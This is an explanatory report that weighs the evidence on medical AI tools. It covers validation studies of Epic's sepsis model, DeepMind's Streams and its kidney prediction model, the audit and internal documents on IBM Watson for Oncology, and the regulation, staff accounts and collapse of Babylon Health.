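Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use and had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

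That definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Epic also replaced the single formula with a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Singh and Tarabichi, who had drawn such different lessons from version 1, were both among the researchers. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare them fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases:

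| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria met | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Alerts per case due within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7 to 14 percent on the same patients. This comparison is more informative than comparing the new figures with Michigan's old AUROC of 0.63. Michigan's figure came from admitted patients only, while the 2026 studies also included people who went home from the emergency department, many of whom are easy to recognize as low-risk.

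Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and found an AUROC of 0.89. Emergency patients who went home made up 68 percent of those encounters. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

The new model also depends much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis, which was version 1's most serious flaw, though the problem may not be entirely gone. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues, using the Sepsis-3 definition, found no drop when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

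Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable in those cases. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, an infection counts only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the results also leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

Even a warning several hours before Sepsis-3 onset may come too late to change treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

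Nobody yet knows whether version 2 saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and Dutta and colleagues kept the scores hidden from staff.

### How the same model can score 0.86 and 0.62

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per hospital stay and 0.62 when calculated per prediction, using the same patients and scores.

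The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a long stay can generate hundreds. To calculate the figure per stay, the researchers used one score from each stay. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else.

This calculation makes the model look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. First, if a patient sets off several alerts on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, it ignores Monday's false alarms and keeps only the scores from just before onset. Second, patients without sepsis stay for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they have little time to produce a high score by chance.

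To calculate the figure per prediction, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, they took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. An alert raised earlier than that counted as false, even if the patient later developed sepsis. This method is closer to the position of a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert. At a threshold of 25, there were about 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by stay, and 24 when counted by prediction.

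However, the AUROC of 0.62 is unusually low. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction four hours ahead, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 eight hours ahead. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model, without local training, which probably explains part of the difference. They also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which excludes any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being more common soon after patients arrive.

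Hospitals can silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, but an early false alarm could then suppress a later correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53.

### Who still uses version 1, and who checks

Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1. These organizations range from single hospitals to large chains, so the number of hospitals using version 1 could be well above 100.

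Since performance varies so much between sites, each hospital needs to test the model on its own patients. Many hospitals do not test their predictive models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports a 2025 *Health Affairs* study in which 61 percent of hospitals using such models had checked their accuracy on local data and 44 percent had checked them for bias. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where the lead researcher works, notes that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run these checks, so hospitals that buy a finished product are less likely to find out if it works badly for them.

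### Streams and the kidney model it did not use

Streams applied a fixed NHS formula to blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. It did not learn from data or make predictions. If a patient's level had risen to at least one and a half times its usual value, or by a set amount within two days, the app sent an alert to a specialist's phone and showed the patient's other results.

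*Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) examined whether Streams' faster alerts improved care. It compared patients at the Royal Free before and after the app arrived in 2017, and also followed a hospital without the app to allow for changes that would have happened anyway.

Specialists reviewed Streams alerts in a median of 14 minutes, but patients were no more likely to have recovered kidney function when they left the hospital. The odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, but the confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.71 is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm. In a companion paper on emergency admissions, staff recognized kidney injury sooner, but recovery again did not immediately improve.

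The average cost of care fell by £2,123 per patient, not counting the cost of the technology. The margin of error ran from £222 to £4,024, so the true saving may have been small. It is also hard to say what produced the saving, because the hospital introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol along with Streams. Patients in the Cleveland sepsis trial did spend more days out of the hospital, but it is similarly hard to separate the effect of the sepsis model from that of the pharmacists involved.

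DeepMind also built a model that, unlike Streams, predicted kidney injury, though people sometimes confuse the two. Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues described it in *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (2019). They trained it on the records of about 700,000 American veterans. It predicted 56 percent of kidney injuries in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for each true one. They tested it on past records, which did not include the Royal Free's patients.

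About 94 percent of the veterans were men, which raised doubts about how well the model would work for women. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a similar model from veterans' records and tested it on other veterans and on patients at a large academic hospital (*Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*). It performed worse for women than for men in both groups. Retraining it on the hospital's more balanced data largely closed the gap at the hospital but not among veterans, so a shortage of women in the original data cannot fully explain it.

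## Audits, regulators, courts and former employees

Auditors, regulators and courts can demand documents, so they can establish some of what tests of a medical tool do not show: what its maker promised, what customers paid and what managers knew about its faults. Former employees may have seen some of this at first hand. These sources rarely settle how accurate a tool is, because auditors mostly check spending and contracts, judges rule on the legal question before them, and an employee may have left before the product was finished.

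### The audit of Watson at MD Anderson

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The Oncology Expert Advisor was to read the records of leukemia and lung cancer patients, advise on their care and match them with clinical trials. The hospital belongs to the University of Texas System, whose auditors later examined the project. McCallion (2017) reports in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* that the auditors found the hospital had spent $62.1 million and doctors had never put the program into clinical use.

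IBM received $39 million of this and the consulting firm PwC $23 million, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, which quotes the audit. Under the contract then in force, the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use," and doctors could use it on patients only to test it. MD Anderson had run internal pilots on its old records system but then switched to Epic's software, and nobody updated the program to work with Epic. IBM ended support for the pilot system in September 2016.

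Most of the auditors' criticism concerned how the hospital had bought the system. MD Anderson skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). Chin, the doctor in charge, did not consider it an IT project, so it also bypassed the usual IT procedures. The auditors said their results were not an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities," so the audit does not prove that Watson gave bad advice at MD Anderson.

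IBM made the same point in its defense, but then claimed "90% accuracy" for the program in lung cancer. According to MM+M, that figure measured how often the program agreed with experts, not its accuracy. IBM also said that MD Anderson could probably have deployed the program if it had chosen to continue. That is hard to reconcile with a contract that described the system as not ready for patients.

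Nobody has fully explained why the project stalled. Chin told the auditors that outside hospitals had shown "a lack of engagement or interest" and that security reviews had taken too long. She gave STAT different reasons, including messy medical records and too little patient data. In the blog post *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore concludes that nobody wanted the product. He points out that about 18 months into the work, the team asked for another $14 million to add five types of leukemia, which it would hardly have done if messy records had been an insurmountable problem. Weak demand could explain why no other hospital tried the program, but not why MD Anderson stopped using it internally. The switch to Epic may have mattered more there, but the evidence is circumstantial.

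### IBM's internal documents on Watson for Oncology

IBM itself used the phrase "unsafe and incorrect". STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes parts of two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of Watson Health. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples" of unsafe and incorrect treatment advice. One doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

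In one example detailed in the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns doctors not to give it to such patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case was part of IBM's testing and did not involve a real patient. STAT found no mention in the documents of anyone being harmed.

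Norden blamed the training. One or two doctors had taught the program how to treat each type of cancer, using between 106 cases (ovarian cancer) and 635 (lung cancer). The doctors had made up the patients in these "synthetic" cases. Memorial Sloan Kettering said IBM had begun with real past cases in 2014 but found invented ones more suitable, because old records reflect outdated treatments and show only what each patient received.

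This is a reasonable argument for inventing cases, but IBM told its customers something different. A page on its website in February 2017 said the program compared patients with "thousands of historical cases." In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients. The documents are better evidence of misleading marketing than of how often Watson's advice was dangerous, since STAT's report gives no error rate.

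They also cast doubt on the concordance studies IBM used to promote the program. One presentation said IBM had designed them "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely." That fits the Manipal study, in which doctors reconsidered only the cases where they had disagreed with Watson. Norden wrote that sophisticated customers would want evidence of lower costs and better care, and that the system was unlikely to provide either. He warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and could seriously damage the business. So at least some IBM managers knew what a proper test would involve and had a commercial reason to avoid one.

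IBM told Fortune (2018) that STAT's account was not "an accurate or timely representation." It said 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, and that it had updated the software 11 times in the past year. The number of hospitals measures only sales. The slides were a year old when IBM responded, so it may have fixed some of the faults.

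Norden had a personal interest, since his slides recommended working with Cota, a cancer data company that he left IBM to join in August 2017. But he was writing for IBM's managers, not the public, and had little to gain by exaggerating the faults of a product he was partly responsible for.

### The Royal Free's patient records

In September 2015, the Royal Free agreed to give DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for building and testing Streams. The public did not learn how much data this involved until April 2016, when Hal Hodson reported it in *New Scientist*.

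Hodson and the legal scholar Julia Powles published a longer critique in 2017, *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. British hospitals can share records without asking patients when the purpose is "direct care," meaning those patients' own treatment. Powles and Hodson argued that direct care could not cover everyone whose records DeepMind received, because most would never need treatment for a kidney injury. DeepMind and the Royal Free responded that the paper contained serious errors and misrepresented how the NHS uses outside companies to process its data.

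The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, largely agreed with the critics about the use of records for testing. In *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO announced that the hospital trust had broken the law, partly because it had not adequately told patients that it would use their data for testing. The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to find a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an outside audit.

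The ICO ruled against the Royal Free, not DeepMind. It treated the hospital as the data controller, which decides how to use personal data, and DeepMind as a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the law firm A&O Shearman (2017) calls DeepMind's involvement "a red herring," because the hospital would have committed much the same breach if it had built and tested the app itself. The firm also notes that nobody had suggested DeepMind used the records for its own purposes.

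The ICO could have fined the Royal Free trust up to £500,000 but did not. A&O Shearman doubts that a fine would have been lawful, since a fine required a breach of a kind likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress." The trust could keep using Streams while it corrected the problems.

The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital's current use of Streams was lawful. This did not settle whether the 2015 transfer had been lawful. Google took over Streams from DeepMind in 2019 and announced in August 2021 that it would withdraw the app.

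Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He used a procedure that lets one person sue for a group without each member signing up, if they all have the "same interest." The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on December 11, 2024, in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another*.

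Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal dismisses representative action under CPR 19.8* explains why the case failed. Whether a patient can expect privacy depends on what the record contains and whether the patient has already made it public. Assessing 1.6 million people individually was impractical, so both sides agreed to judge the claim by a hypothetical member with the weakest possible case, a patient whose record held only trivial or already public information. That patient would probably lose or win only token damages, so the whole group's claim failed under the "same interest" rule.

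The judges did not decide that the transfer was lawful. They accepted that some patients probably had valid claims and might win if they sued individually. They also suggested that a claim for a more narrowly defined group might have gone to trial, but Prismall had already withdrawn and reissued his case once, and they refused him a third attempt. The decision is better evidence of how hard it is to bring mass privacy claims in England than of what DeepMind did with the records.

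### Babylon and its regulators

Two British regulators oversaw Babylon. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects medical services, which included Babylon's video appointments with doctors. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, which can include software such as Babylon's symptom checker.

In 2017, a Care Quality Commission (CQC) report found that Babylon's service was unsafe in some respects and that its doctors did not always prescribe appropriately. Babylon threatened to sue and suggested that the chief inspector might be biased because of his links to another health care organization. Prospect's *The inside story of Babylon Health* (2020) recounts that the company later dropped the threat and that the CQC rated it "Good" in 2019. Neither the report nor the rating concerned the accuracy of the symptom checker.

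David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, began testing Babylon's symptom checker in 2017 and posted dozens of screen recordings online under a pseudonym. In some of them he described symptoms of a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung, and the program told him he could deal with the problem at home. *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (Powell, 2026) describes another of his examples, in which the program sent a man with chest pain to the emergency department but gave a woman with the same symptoms information about panic attacks and advised her to see a GP.

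Babylon called Watkins a "troll" when he revealed his identity in February 2020. It denied that its program made significant triage errors and said that it had fixed any problems immediately. His recordings are strong evidence that particular errors occurred, but they cannot show how common errors were, because he was looking for them. In the published tests on written cases, 3 to 5 percent of the program's triage advice was unsafe. At that rate, a determined tester could find dozens of errors, and a program with hundreds of thousands of users could put many people at risk, especially if the errors include missed heart attacks.

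The MHRA responded slowly. Babylon had described its symptom checker as a class 1 device, the lowest-risk category, in which manufacturers generally certify their own products. According to Powell, the agency updated its guidance in 2020, said it would reclassify Babylon's devices and began looking into how the company handled safety complaints. In 2021 the news site TechCrunch reported that the agency had "concerns" about Babylon and had identified a gap in the law on triage chatbots.

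Powell argues that Babylon evaded regulation by being vague about what its products did. The vagueness did help, but the rules were also weak. They did not require an independent check of how well the app worked before the public used it.

### What former Babylon employees said

Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, joined Babylon in late 2016 and worked on regulatory affairs. He told MedCity News that the supposed AI was then "just decision trees within spreadsheets" (*Babylon Health's CEO 'Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes'*). In a decision tree, each answer leads to a fixed next question until the program reaches a recommendation. Harvey told Sifted that junior doctors had written these paths (*The rise — and fall — of Babylon*, 2023).

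Harvey's remark about spreadsheets describes Babylon's early technology, though people often quote it as if it applied throughout the company's life. He said that the company was quickly building a replacement, the probability model that it tested against doctors in 2018. He left in late 2017, before that test.

His account of the newer system, in which doctors supplied the probabilities, largely agrees with the company's 2018 paper. An anonymous former employee complained to Watkins by email that the estimates were poor and the program was "not AI at all." The complaint about quality may be fair, but researchers have built AI systems from experts' probability estimates for decades. Babylon misled people more by implying that the program learned medicine from vast amounts of data.

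The accounts of staged demonstrations are more damaging. Harvey said staff slept in the office for several nights to build an impressive display for a BBC film crew, and that it looked nothing like the real product. At the June 2018 event where Babylon announced its exam result, founder Ali Parsa showed a video of a patient using a new diagnostic service and told the audience, "None of this is a show." Two former senior employees told Sifted a marketing firm had made the video as a mock-up. One said Babylon had built several parts of the service but not all of it.

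Most of these accounts appeared after Babylon collapsed, when former employees had less to fear from the confidentiality agreements they had signed. By then they also knew that it had failed, which can make early doubts seem clearer than they were. Sifted's sources remembered enthusiasm too, and one said staff had expected Babylon to become "the Google of healthcare."

### Why Babylon collapsed

Babylon's business depended on its technology reducing how often patients needed a doctor. In England the NHS paid it a fixed sum for each registered patient, about £155 in 2019–20, according to Kampmann's *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence* (2024). Every additional appointment therefore reduced its margin.

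Babylon's patients were younger and healthier than average, but they saw doctors more often than the company had expected. An independent evaluation found that 55 percent had used the symptom checker, and that they did not think it replaced a consultation. Parsa admitted in 2022 that Babylon lost money on every patient in Britain. A more accurate symptom checker might not have solved this problem, because people who get good advice from an app may still want to see a doctor.

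Babylon's American contracts involved much larger sums because the fixed payments had to cover hospital and specialist care as well as appointments with its own doctors. Revenue reached $1.1 billion in 2022, most of it from the United States. The cost of care rose at a similar rate, and a symptom checker could do little to reduce the hospital bills of people who were already seriously ill.

Babylon had also misjudged its customers. Many of its Medicaid patients in Missouri had no smartphone or one too basic to run the app. A former employee told Sifted that the company had to build a web version and send staff door to door to sign people up, at an extra cost of $3 million to $5 million. In Asia, Babylon had to hire local doctors to adapt the program because a fever and headache that suggest a cold in Britain might mean dengue there.

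These losses made Babylon dependent on new investment. In October 2021 it went public in New York by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market to buy a private business. The deal valued Babylon at $4.2 billion. But most of the SPAC's investors withdrew their money, and Kampmann reports that Babylon raised $229 million instead of the $575 million it had sought. A year later its shares were worth 37 cents each.

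Babylon borrowed heavily, cut jobs and gave up NHS contracts, but its quarterly losses had still doubled to $63.2 million by early 2023. Its main lender, AlbaCore, tried to take it private, and the company became insolvent that August. eMed bought one of Babylon's British subsidiaries for £500,000. By October, sales of Babylon's assets had brought in less than $7 million. Telecare Aware cites a local report that Babylon's Rwandan service, which had 2.4 million users, closed altogether.

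Other health technology companies that went public through SPACs also did badly. According to Telecare Aware's summary of an analysis by the investor Halle Tecco, 30.4 percent had gone bankrupt and only one, or 4.3 percent, was a success. The percentages imply a group of only 23 companies, and weak companies may have been more likely to go public this way. Even so, a company with better technology could have failed in the same conditions.

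The two scholarly case studies emphasize different causes. Kampmann, who interviewed 81 people and examined company filings, concludes that the AI never lived up to its publicity and that Babylon never found a profitable way to sell its services. Powell puts more weight on "blitzscaling," a strategy of growing as fast as possible and worrying about profits later. She relies largely on press coverage and company documents, so her study is more useful on how Babylon presented itself than on its finances. For example, she describes a project with a hospital trust in Wolverhampton that Babylon promoted as serving 300,000 people, although only 5,000 signed up.

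Losses on contracts probably contributed most to Babylon's collapse, and the failed fundraising left it little time to fix them. Its technology was a less direct cause. Investors and customers paid for savings that the software was supposed to produce but never did. Failing to produce savings is different from giving patients the wrong diagnosis, although critics often treat the company's bankruptcy as proof that its symptom checker was dangerous.

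Parsa called the SPAC listing his "biggest mistake" in a 2022 interview with Sifted, and said that some of his investors had pushed for it. A former senior leader recalled that Parsa privately agreed Babylon should concentrate on one area of care, but said this would break the company's promises to investors. Parsa held 83.1 percent of the voting rights after the listing, which gave him more power than most founders to resist investor pressure. He did not respond to questions from Sifted or MedCity News after the collapse. In November 2024 he announced a new company, Quadrivia, which is developing an AI assistant for clinicians.
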